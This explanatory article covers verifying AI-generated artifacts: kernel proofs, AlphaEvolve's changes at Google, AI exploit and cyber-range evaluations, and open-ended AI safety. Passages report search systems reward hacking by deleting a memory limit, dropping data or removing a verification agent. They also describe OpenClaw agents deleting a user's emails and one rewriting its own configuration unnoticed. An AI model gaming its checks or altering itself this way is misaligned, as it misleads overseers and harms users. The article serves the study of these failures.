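| Passed and ran over 20% faster | 30% | 35% |
| Best speed gain on withheld inputs | 66.5% | 68.6% |
| Cost of calls to the language model | $0.0535 | $0.0782 |

Both searches used the same checks, so a candidate that passed with certificates is no more likely to be correct than one that passed without them. Certificates reduced wasted attempts and lowered the cost per passing candidate by 10.7%, but the best result barely changed. The experiment was also small, with model calls that cost only a few cents.

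The finished functions ran about 14 and 24 times faster than the originals, including the time to move data to and from the GPU. Experts had already written a GPU version of one of them. The generated code processed 14.9% more inputs per second than that version on the GPU itself, but was only about 3% faster with data transfers included. The researchers have not yet measured how much time the new code would save in a full simulation.

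### Proving kernels correct

Tests are especially poor at finding bugs that depend on timing. A GPU runs many *threads*, or sequences of instructions, at the same time. If one thread overwrites data that another is still reading, the result depends on which gets there first, a fault known as a *data race*. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a kernel of about 300 lines that lacks one instruction to make the threads wait for each other. On a particular GPU the threads may always happen to run in a safe order, so the kernel can pass every test and then fail on different hardware.

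Several tools now use proofs to check GPU kernels instead of testing them on sample inputs. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents the first program that checks whether two GPU kernels always give the same output. *ProofWright* (2025) describes a system that proved that 74% of the AI-written kernels for KernelBench's simplest tasks had no data races or memory errors, taking about three minutes per kernel.

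LARK has AI agents write Lean proofs that a kernel matches its PyTorch reference on every allowed input. People review a model of the GPU once for each programming language, and Lean checks everything the agents write. The agents have to prove that the kernel has no data races before they prove anything about its output. With different language models writing the proofs, LARK verified 10 of 12 simple kernels and all five that combined several operations.

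The proofs treat every number as exact, so they don't cover rounding errors. A kernel could use too little precision, which is the most common exploit in SOL-ExecBench, and still have a valid proof. The model also assumes that the GPU has unlimited memory, so a kernel with a proof could write outside the space a real program has reserved for it. Users still need to run numerical tests, check memory use and measure speed.

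Zhang, Nie and colleagues applied LARK to ten kernels picked at random from popular open-source software for running language models. It verified nine and found a previously unreported data race in the tenth.

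## AlphaEvolve's changes to Google's data centres and chips

A faulty kernel in a benchmark lowers a score, but a faulty scheduling program in a data centre can disrupt services that millions of people use. Google has used AlphaEvolve on systems of this kind. Novikov and colleagues describe four engineering results, each with its own protection against errors:

| What AlphaEvolve changed | What protected correctness | Reported gain |
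|---|---|---|
| The formula that ranks machines for new jobs | Google's scheduler had already excluded unsuitable machines | 0.7% of computing capacity |
| The sizes of the pieces in a matrix multiplication | The multiplication itself stayed the same | 23% faster kernel, 1% less training time |
| An arithmetic circuit in an AI chip | Verification, then review by chip designers | No figure given |
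| Low-level code for running a language model | Random tests, then human experts | 32% faster kernel |

Google put the first two into production and the third into the design of a chip. The paper reports the fourth as a successful optimisation but does not say that Google deployed it.

### A formula for choosing machines

Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns each new job to a machine. A machine with free memory but no free processor cores can't take another job, so its memory is *stranded*. Assigning jobs is a form of online bin packing in which every item has two sizes, processor use and memory use.

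AlphaEvolve started from the formula Google was already using and evolved a new one. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

and the highest score is best. Suppose a job needs 2 cores and 8 gigabytes (GB) of memory:

| Free on the machine | *c* | *m* | Score |
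|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cores, 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |
| 4 cores, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| 2 cores, 8 GB | 1 | 1 | −4.0 |
| 4 cores, 80 GB | 0.5 | 0.1 | −5.8 |

The terms *c* + *m* give better scores to machines with plenty of room. The two fractions penalise imbalance because they add up to 2 when the job takes equal shares of both resources and to more when the shares differ. The last machine scores worst because the job would leave it with 2 cores and 72 GB. One more job of the same kind would use up the cores and strand the remaining 64 GB.

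The formula ranks the exact fit third, although the usual best-fit rule would choose it. Whether that is a good decision depends on which jobs arrive next, so nobody can tell by inspecting the formula. Novikov and colleagues describe the formula as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity. FunSearch's bin-packing heuristics did well on some workloads and badly on others, so the formula may not suit another company.

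### Limiting the damage a bad formula can do

Borg first identifies the available machines that can run the job. The formula ranks only those machines, and Borg also considers other objectives. Novikov and colleagues therefore call the scheduling decisions "effectively correct by construction".

Suppose a mistake reversed the sign of the formula, so that the worst machine got the highest score. The job in the example would go to the machine with 4 free cores and 80 GB. Google would waste memory, but the job would still run. This protection works even against untested formulas, because a formula cannot add a machine to the list.

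The protection relies on the rest of Borg, because the formula may rank a machine first if Borg wrongly lists it as suitable. The formula would also divide by zero for a job that requests no processor capacity, so the surrounding code has to handle such jobs.

A suitable machine can also be a bad choice for reasons the formula leaves out. For example, if many copies of one service end up on the same machine, a single hardware failure stops them all. Another part of the scheduler has to manage this risk.

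Google also considered deep reinforcement learning, which would have produced a neural network instead of a formula. Novikov and colleagues say they chose AlphaEvolve because its code performed better and was easier to understand, debug, predict and deploy. The example above supports their claim that the code is easier to understand, since a few lines of arithmetic are enough to see what each term does.

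### From a simulator to every data centre

Borg's list of suitable machines protects individual jobs but doesn't show whether a formula saves capacity. Google estimated the saving with a simulator based on historical snapshots of the jobs and machines in its data centres. The researchers then tested the winning formula on recent workloads that the search had not used. It beat the existing formula, and Google introduced it across all its data centres.

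Measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator. On average, the new formula recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, which would otherwise be stranded. Novikov and colleagues report that it had been in production for over a year by the public announcement in May 2025.

The agreement is good evidence that the saving is real, because a flaw in the simulator could not have produced the later measurements. The exact size of the saving is less certain, because the paper does not say how Google made the comparison. If Google compared its data centres before and after the change, a different mix of jobs could explain part of the 0.7%. Running the old and new formulas at the same time on similar groups of machines would avoid this problem.

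An average can also hide rare failures. The formula could recover 0.7% over a year and still do worse than its predecessor during an unusual surge in demand. Testing on historical snapshots can reveal such failures only if the snapshots include such surges, and the unseen test workloads could not include jobs that nobody had yet submitted.

In *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (December 2025) gave the same 0.7% figure and described the saving as continuous, but did not say whether anyone had measured it again. A new measurement would be useful because the mix of jobs may have changed since Google adopted the formula.

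### Faster training for Gemini

Chips multiply large matrices in pieces called *tiles*, because the whole calculation does not fit in their fastest memory. For two 4×4 matrices, the first entry of the answer is

$$c_{11} = (a_{11}b_{11} + a_{12}b_{21}) + (a_{13}b_{31} + a_{14}b_{41})$$

With tiles of width 2, the chip calculates each bracket separately and then adds the results. Other widths group the four products differently but give the same total. The tile size affects speed because it determines how much data the chip has to move and when.

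AlphaEvolve evolved a heuristic that picks tile sizes for a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Google's Gemini models. AlphaEvolve could not alter the multiplication itself, so a bad heuristic would make the kernel slow but not mathematically wrong, provided the kernel handles every tile size correctly. Different tile sizes may still change the last digits of the results because of rounding.

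The evaluator timed the kernel on real TPUs, Google's own AI chips, so it needed no simulator. The researchers collected matrix sizes that people at Google used, gave half of them to the search and kept the other half for testing. The new heuristic made the kernel 23% faster on average than the one experts had designed, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of the training time.

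Google's estimate of the engineering time saved is much rougher. The paper says AlphaEvolve reduced months of work to days, while the announcement says it reduced weeks of work to days.

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so in this case an AI system sped up its own training. A single 1% saving has a small effect. It shortens a 100-day training run by one day, and halving the time would take about 69 such savings in succession. The evaluator scored only the kernel's running time, not what Google would do with the time saved, such as training larger models, or whether faster AI development is desirable.

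### Removing bits from a chip circuit

AlphaEvolve also rewrote part of the circuit that multiplies matrices in a TPU, removing bits that the circuit did not need. The aim was to reduce the circuit's area and power use without changing what it calculates.

A circuit that adds two numbers can have a bit it doesn't need. Two 4-bit numbers are each at most 15, so their sum is at most 30 and fits in 5 bits. If the circuit has a sixth bit for the sum, that bit is always 0, and removing it changes no answer. A computer can confirm this by trying all 256 pairs of inputs. Two 32-bit inputs have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs, too many to try, so engineers need other methods.

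Novikov and colleagues required the new circuit to pass "robust verification methods", which they do not name. TPU designers then confirmed that it was correct. This caution makes sense because engineers usually can't repair a faulty circuit once the chip is made.

Correctness was well protected here, but the benefit is doubtful. Google's *synthesis tools*, the software that turns a circuit description into a detailed design, independently found the same improvement, so the finished chip might have been just as small and efficient without AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues argue that finding such improvements earlier in the design process still helps.

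### Testing attention code, then asking experts

*Attention* is the part of a language model that relates each word to the others. Google's compiler had already produced highly optimised low-level code for it, in a format that engineers read for debugging but rarely edit. AlphaEvolve directly edited this code for one widely used model running on GPUs.

Unlike the scheduling formula, this code could produce wrong answers. The evaluator compared every modified version with the original on random inputs, a test that can miss rare faults. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. Testing first saves the experts time, since automatic tests can reject most bad candidates and the experts need to study only the final version.

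The experts' conclusion covers much more than the tests do, but it depends on their reasoning. Novikov and colleagues do not mention a machine-checked proof of the kind LARK produces for GPU kernels. In the new version, the attention kernel is 32% faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs is 15% faster. Both figures apply to the one configuration that the researchers optimised.

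### Which engineering problems have reliable evaluators?

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have studied where this kind of search works. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, applied it to 11 problems in computer systems, mostly with OpenEvolve, an open-source program based on AlphaEvolve. Each search cost $20 or less. The researchers concluded that a problem is suitable if it meets three conditions:

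1. The change affects a small, isolated part of the system.
2. The evaluator can reliably tell which of two solutions performs better and whether both produce the same output.
3. Each evaluation is fast and cheap.

A *load balancer*, which spreads requests over several servers, easily meets the second condition. If all the servers run the same service, any of them can answer a request correctly, so the evaluator only has to measure how evenly the work is spread. The condition is much harder to meet for a *query plan*, the series of steps a database follows to answer a question, because no general method can decide whether two arbitrary plans always give the same answer. Some changes, such as combining tables in a different order, are still known to be safe.

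Every allowed choice of Google's scheduling formula and tile sizes gives a valid result, as with the load balancer. Changes to the circuit and the attention code could alter their outputs, more like changes to the query plan, so Google needed separate evidence that the outputs had stayed the same.

The Berkeley researchers drew these conditions from their own projects, which were not a random sample of engineering problems. In one project, the task was to schedule work on cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at any moment. When the evaluator covered only one pattern of availability, the resulting policy did worse on others. Google's use of unseen workloads protects against this kind of overfitting if the workloads are varied enough.

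In another project, several AI agents wrote software together, and the evaluator deducted points for failures, including failures in verification. This led the search to remove the agent that did the verifying. An earlier evolved version had raised the success rate on programming tasks from 40% to 53%, but without that agent the rate fell to 30%.

### Keeping constraints out of the search's reach

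Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, found that reward hacking was more frequent and harder to spot when the language model could rewrite a whole file instead of a marked section. One program was supposed to place AI models on GPUs without exceeding the GPUs' memory. The search deleted the variable that held the memory limit and let the program continue after the resulting error. Another program was supposed to find cheap routes for copying data between cloud regions. The search left out some of the data, which cut the cost by 90%.

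Both exploits altered code that the search didn't need to change. If the memory limit and the code that sends the data are outside the marked section, the search can't remove them. Restricting edits also rules out some good designs, so the researchers recommend starting with small edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety.

Even with these restrictions, the search needs a good evaluator. Some AI models consist of many sub-networks called *experts*, and one task was to spread them over GPUs so that each GPU had a similar amount of work. The search got a high score by giving 97% of the experts zero weight. The researchers fixed this by requiring at least one copy of every expert.

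A simulator can have similar gaps. One simulator in the first Berkeley study treated every database operation as taking the same time, so a search could favour a schedule that works well only when that is true. Cheng and colleagues point out that how detailed a simulator needs to be depends partly on which solutions the search might try. They recommend moving from quick estimates to more detailed simulators and finally to the real system.

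### Fast databases that lose data

Cheng and colleagues also argue that new solutions to performance problems usually preserve correctness, or that it is relatively easy to check whether they do. That is too optimistic for systems in which many users change the same data at once. Suppose a counter holds 10 and two users' programs each add 1. If both programs read 10 before either writes its answer, both write 11 and one update is lost, so the total is wrong however fast the database runs.

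In *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks*, Zheng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave an AI system called Jitskit a $50 budget to build a fast database for their hardware, with requirements written in ordinary English. The database was fast but lost updates. On different hardware, Jitskit produced an efficient program with a data race, which its tests missed and the researchers found by reading the code.

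Two examples are too few to show how common such faults are, but they illustrate why isolation matters, because a formula that only returns a score for each machine cannot lose an update. For code that handles shared data, Zheng and colleagues propose writing a formal specification, searching automatically for executions that break it, and then producing a machine-checked proof. This would also keep the search for better programs from improving a fast program that does the wrong thing.

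### Later uses at Google and elsewhere

In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues reported that Google now regularly uses AlphaEvolve to design TPUs. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, said one circuit was so counterintuitive yet efficient that Google built it into its next generation of chips. This may be a different circuit from the one in 2025, which the paper called a simple rewrite.

The report also covers Spanner, Google's large distributed database, which periodically merges its stored files. AlphaEvolve improved the rules for these merges and reduced the extra data they write by 20%. It also found better rules for choosing which items to remove from a full *cache*, a small, fast store of frequently used data. As with the scheduling formula, a poor rule would probably waste time or space without corrupting the data, provided the code that merges files and retrieves data stays fixed. The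 report gives the gains but does not describe the checks or any failures.

Since July 2026, any Google Cloud customer has been able to use AlphaEvolve with their own evaluator. The retailer Coolblue used it to forecast demand and added a strict penalty for forecasts that were too low, which could leave it short of stock. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) lists four steps for customers: define the problem, write the scoring function, run the search and deploy the result directly in production. The list has no separate step for testing on unseen data or for expert review, although Google relied on both for its own systems. Customers can add those steps themselves. Dmitrii Batkovich, engineering director at the software company JetBrains, says that there, "Engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release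 decision."

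## Software exploits: products that work and do harm

Google's engineers hoped that AlphaEvolve's changes would pass their checks, but a software exploit that passes its check can do harm. An exploit takes advantage of a flaw in a system, called a *vulnerability*, for example to give an outsider control of a server. An exploit that is confirmed to work can threaten every system that still has the flaw, but it also gives the people who maintain those systems firm evidence that there is a flaw to repair.

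### Why exploits are easy to check

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an AI system can break into a server. The tester stores a random string of 128 bits in a file that outsiders should not be able to read, and asks the system for the string. A blind guess would be right with probability

$$\frac{1}{2^{128}} \approx 3 \times 10^{-39}$$

so a correct answer shows that the secret got out. The string works as a certificate, because the tester can compare it with the original in an instant without understanding the attack. The check can still mislead if the string leaked some other way, for instance through a log file that the tester forgot to protect.

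A single successful run is enough to confirm an exploit, because an exploit has to work only once, whereas a GPU kernel has to give the right output on every allowed input.

*Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company VulnCheck run exploits on targets they have built. By mid-August 2026 they had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups that year, compared with just over 20,000 in all of 2025. Fake exploits written by AI are now common for well-known vulnerabilities, although the team most often rejects a repository because it contains no exploit code. Even a fake that looks convincing to a reader fails when someone runs it on a real target.

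Organisations that evaluate AI models take advantage of this. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) uses a benchmark that tests whether a model can develop a complete exploit for a given vulnerability. The testing company Irregular has another benchmark, with 226 challenges on real systems. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

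### The AI Security Institute's hardest network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to attack without human help. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had solved AISI's hardest range. Zero Energy represents the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI had deliberately left a weak route into its earlier ranges for models to find, but not into this one. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design.

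Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that, to succeed, a model had to recover a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research part of the network. The models received that objective and no further guidance.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
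| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An unrelated technical fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times in a row, but it might not always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have such a run about 5% of the time, because 0.78¹² ≈ 0.05, so we can be 95% confident that Astra's rate under these conditions is above roughly 78%. That is still a large advance on April, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier AISI range. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, on a small and weakly defended network. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are less conclusive, and AISI accepts that more time or different prompts might have changed the outcome.

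The test conditions favoured the attacker in several ways. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit a model's help with hacking, so the results do not describe the public versions. Automated protection ran on the network, but no security team watched for or responded to intruders, so the test did not measure whether the models could avoid detection. AISI also disabled one Windows security feature that worked poorly in the simulation, and the computers lacked the latest security updates.

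Other conditions are harder to interpret. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but less to search. The models had no internet access. AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", since better tools or a human partner could improve on it.

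A more important problem was a setup error that gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The password check could not detect this error, because a model recovers the same data whichever route it takes. The result is strong evidence that these models can take over a hardened network from a foothold inside it, and weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

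AISI says its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's safety framework. Under OpenAI's definition, one way for a model to reach that level is to develop exploits for previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", which a test on a single simulated network cannot establish. Another is to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from only a high-level goal, which Zero Energy tests much more directly.

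### More known flaws, but few known attacks

Defenders can use the same abilities to find weaknesses before attackers do. In a two-week project, AISI staff used several leading models to search a test version of their research platform for faulty settings, and fixed a number of real problems. Claude's discovery of the bug in Lean's runtime while testing lean-zip was similarly useful to the people who could repair it.

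Such searches have greatly increased the number of known vulnerabilities. Each one in the main public catalogue gets a number, known as a CVE. VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, already more than twice the 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to AI-assisted searches.

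Attackers are known to use only a small share of these flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* counted 495 CVEs for which evidence of real attacks first appeared in the first half of the year. That was equal to 1.4% of the number published, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Among 1,061 flaws found with AI tools, 14 were exploited, a similar rate of 1.3%.

Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports figures from Cisco's security researchers showing that published vulnerabilities rose by 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities rose by 37%. The exploited share fell, but defenders still had more attacked flaws to deal with. Both lists miss attacks that nobody noticed, and attackers may yet exploit some of the newest flaws.

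Microsoft's October updates covered 1,415 vulnerabilities. The company rated 85 critical, but attackers had exploited only one of the 1,415. A severity rating describes what an attack could do, so it is a poor guide to which flaws attackers will choose. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) advises security teams to consider evidence of exploitation, how exposed each system is and how much its failure would harm the business.

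Old flaws can also do more damage than new ones. On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses involved was new. Many real attackers do not need the kind of original research that AISI's models did to get through a hardened network, because their targets have neglected basic precautions.

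### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and publishes a ledger of them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the figures for 2 November:

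| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the model reported | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside reviewers | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those reviewers | 6,009 |
| Marked in the ledger as disclosed | 5,087 |
| Marked in the ledger as fixed | 217 |

The number fixed is 4.3% of the number disclosed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic had recorded nearly 12,000 new findings since September but only 15 new fixes.

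Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's own figures and concluded that it is partly fair but partly rests on a misreading. Comparing 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings would be misleading, because outside reviewers had checked only about a sixth of the findings. The ledger also leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and repair in their own products. The number of fixes is also uncertain. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives 629 confirmed patches for the same 5,087 vulnerabilities, which still leaves about seven in eight without a confirmed fix.

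Fixing a flaw takes more human work than confirming it. A maintainer has to find the cause, change the code without breaking anything else and release an update, which users then have to install. Some reports also turn out not to matter. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner did not describe vulnerabilities. Outside reviewers had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they examined, and 34 reports on one project are too few to overturn that figure.

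A working exploit can settle such disputes, because the maintainer can run it and see what happens. The maintainer can then use it to test the repair. The repair has failed if the exploit still works on the new version, but it may be incomplete even if the exploit stops working, since a slightly different attack might still succeed.

The maintainer's copy of the exploit is also dangerous if it leaks before users have updated. People who find vulnerabilities commonly give maintainers a set period to act before the details become public. Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day period for serious vulnerabilities in January 2027. A short period puts pressure on slow maintainers, but it can also expose users whose software has no fix yet.

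### Correctness does not determine harm

A mathematical result can be dangerous in the same way. Many websites have used RSA, a form of encryption in which a public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who finds the two primes can work out the private key. For a toy key containing 10,403, the answer is

$$10{,}403 = 101 \times 103$$

and a single multiplication confirms it. For a real key, the numbers would have hundreds of digits, but checking the answer would still take a computer a tiny fraction of a second. The factors could let a criminal impersonate a bank that relies on the key. If the key belongs to a discarded test machine, they may be useless to anyone. The equation is equally true in both cases, and it stays true after the bank replaces its key.

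An artifact *a* is correct if it meets its specification *S*. Whether using it causes harm also depends on who uses it, on what target and when. Suppose a hospital tests an exploit on an isolated copy of its server, and a criminal then runs the same exploit on the real one. Only the second use endangers patients. A checker that receives only *a* and *S* gets the same inputs both times, so its verdict *V*(*a*, *S*) cannot distinguish the harmful use from the harmless one, even if the checker never makes a mistake.

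Incorrect artifacts can be harmful or harmless too:

| | Harmful use | Harmless use |
|---|---|---|
| The exploit gains access as specified | A criminal runs it on a hospital's server | The hospital runs it on an isolated copy |
| The exploit fails to gain access | It crashes the hospital's server instead | It does nothing |

All four combinations of correctness and safety in use are possible, so neither property guarantees the other or rules it out. The result of the check is still useful evidence about risk, because a working exploit is usually more dangerous than a fake.

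One response is to include more of a program's surroundings in the specification, as the research programme for guaranteed safe AI proposes. For example, a specification could require an exploit to run only on machines with a signed permission from their owner. A proof could establish that the code obeys this rule, but not that the person who signed the permission owned the machine. A criminal with a copy of the code could also delete the permission check, and the proof would not apply to the altered program.

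AI companies therefore also check the people who use their models, which makes sense because an attacker and a defender may ask for the same exploit. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter cyber safeguards and keeps a more permissive version for approved security users. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at Anthropic. However, the NCSC says that attackers are already using cheap, capable open models and buying access to other models from illegal resellers, so many of them never go through a company's vetting.

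## What checkable products imply for AI systems valued for surprising results

An *open-ended* AI system is built to keep producing results that are new and hard to predict. Some researchers worry that nobody can judge such a system's safety in advance, because nobody knows what it will produce. Checking each product before use answers part of this worry. For example, a tester can run an exploit once the system has written it, and proofs and programs can also be checked once written. But this works only for some kinds of product, and only if the search itself does no harm.

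### Why unpredictable results look unsafe

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) contrasts directed search, which optimises a stated objective, with open-ended search. In open-ended search, the designer sets up incentives and waits to see what emerges, much as a regulator sets the rules of an economy without choosing its products. The paper's main example of open-ended search is biological evolution, which selected only for survival and reproduction but produced human intelligence.

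Such indirect control can go badly wrong. People released cane toads in Australia to solve a problem, and the toads caused great ecological damage without solving it. Ecoffet and colleagues made few firm recommendations and left open whether designers can keep an open-ended search safe without losing its creativity.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, gave the idea a precise definition. An observer watches a system produce a series of artifacts and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting artifact number *T* after seeing the first *t*. The system is open-ended for that observer if its artifacts are both novel and learnable:

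$$\text{Novel: for all } t<T \text{ there is a } T'>T \text{ with } \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

$$\text{Learnable: for all } t<t'<T,\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Some invented numbers show the pattern:

| | Error on artifact 30 | Error on artifact 40 |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing 10 artifacts | 5 | 8 |
| After seeing 20 artifacts | 3 | 6 |

The errors grow from left to right because later artifacts are more surprising, and shrink from top to bottom because the observer learns from experience. A television showing random static is not open-ended, because a viewer soon learns all they can about the noise.

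Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that novelty makes safety hard to certify. They define the risk of a future artifact *A* as the harm *h* that an observer expects from it, given *M*ₜ, what the observer has learned by time *t*:

$$R_t(A) = \mathbb{E}[h(A) \mid M_t]$$

A system may produce one artifact with an acceptable level of risk and later produce a stranger one that exceeds it. A safety certificate issued today is therefore weak evidence about what the system will produce next year. Sheth and colleagues want developers to evaluate such systems continuously instead of certifying them once.

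### The argument from checking afterwards

Sheth and colleagues answer three objections to their position: that open-ended systems may regulate themselves, that they can help make other AI systems more robust, and that safety rules may fail or hold back useful research. They do not consider the objection that people can check each result before using it. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and Lean suggest an argument of that kind, with four premises:

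1. The search produces an artifact that has no effect until somebody uses it.
2. A reliable check exists for the artifact, even if nobody predicted it.
3. The check covers everything that matters for safe use.
4. The search and the check do no serious harm themselves.

If all four hold, people can safely use a result that nobody could have predicted.

The risk *R*ₜ is an observer's forecast, made before the artifact exists, but a checker examines the artifact itself. A computer can check a cap set from its list of points, without a theory about which points the search would choose. The check works equally well on the first set and the millionth, so nobody has to treat a pass for one set as evidence about another.

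This weakens another claim by Sheth and colleagues, that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety necessarily worsens the third. A faster search for surprising cap sets is no less safe, because checking each set takes well under a second. The trade-off exists only where checks are slow or unreliable, or where the search itself can do damage.

Hughes and colleagues add that people need at least a partial understanding of new artifacts to oversee the system. Checking correctness requires less understanding. Several kernels accepted Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone could explain it from start to finish. But people still need to understand a result well enough to decide what to do with it, and a kernel's check doesn't give them that understanding.

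A proof or a list of points has no effect until somebody uses it, but an AI agent acts on its own. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) presents a system whose products are AI agents that keep improving. Its developers are confident that their work "was never unsafe" but accept that scaled-up versions could be.

Sheth and colleagues describe an agent, built with the software OpenClaw, that was working through a user's email. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software condensed the earlier text and lost an instruction to ask before acting. The agent began deleting emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. The deletions were themselves the agent's output, so nobody could have inspected a finished product before they happened.

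Another OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly task that added new instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. A check of the original agent would not have covered the altered one. Developers can partly restore the first premise by making an agent submit a plan or proposed change that has no effect until someone approves it.

### Few fields have a fast and decisive check

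Mathematics and program search have most of the properties that Wei lists as making a task easy to check, while biomedicine has few. Zitnik (2026) observes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that in mathematics a system can often check a candidate as soon as it exists and at negligible cost. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

Slow testing is enough to rule out a search like FunSearch, which tested millions of candidates. If each laboratory test takes a week, a million tests would take about 19,000 years in sequence, or 19 years with 1,000 running at a time.

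A partly informative test also leaves doubt about every candidate that passes. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 possible drugs, of which 10 work, and a test passes 90% of those that work and 10% of those that do not. It passes 9 working drugs and 99 useless ones, so only 8% of the passing drugs work. A second, independent test with the same error rates would raise this to 45%. But tests often share a weakness. For example, a drug that works on cells in a dish but not in people could pass any number of tests on cells.

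Doctors cannot finish checking a new drug before anyone uses it, because the last check is a clinical trial, in which people take the drug while its safety is still uncertain. Doctors can limit the danger with small doses and close monitoring.

Li compares what a successful check supports for different kinds of AI system:

| AI system | What a successful check supports | What it does not support |
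|---|---|---|
| Program or proof search | The candidate meets the stated constraints | A broad explanation of how something in nature works |
| Group of agents proposing treatments | The hypothesis holds under the reported test conditions | A clinically validated therapy |
| Robotic laboratory | The laboratory made its targets by the stated criteria | A material or chemical that is ready to use |

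When a system chooses its own problems, somebody also has to decide which ones are worth solving. Lean can check the proof of a theorem that nobody had thought of, but not whether the theorem matters. Hughes and colleagues warn that an open-ended system could end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins.

AI models are not yet reliable substitutes for expert judgment about research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The researchers discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgments in which the researchers reported strong confidence, which left 92 pairs.

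| | Agreement with the researchers' preferences |
|---|---|
| Experienced researcher (estimate) | 77% |
| Best model, Claude Fable 5 | 60% |
| Guessing | 50% |

An expert therefore beats guessing by 27 percentage points, and the model beats it by 10. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error puts the model's score between about 50% and 70%, so the model may be hardly better than guessing. The benchmark also measures agreement with experts' preferences, not whether the projects succeed, so even a model that scored 100% would have met a much weaker standard than a proof kernel sets.

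A model used as a judge can also rate weak work far too highly. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compares models' verdicts on research proposals with those of experts. Llama 3.3, an older open model, correctly identified every proposal that the experts considered sound but only 5.4% of the weak ones. A prompt that demanded harsher criticism raised the share of weak proposals it identified to 55.6%, but the model then rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. In a search that used such a judge, weak ideas could earn high scores.

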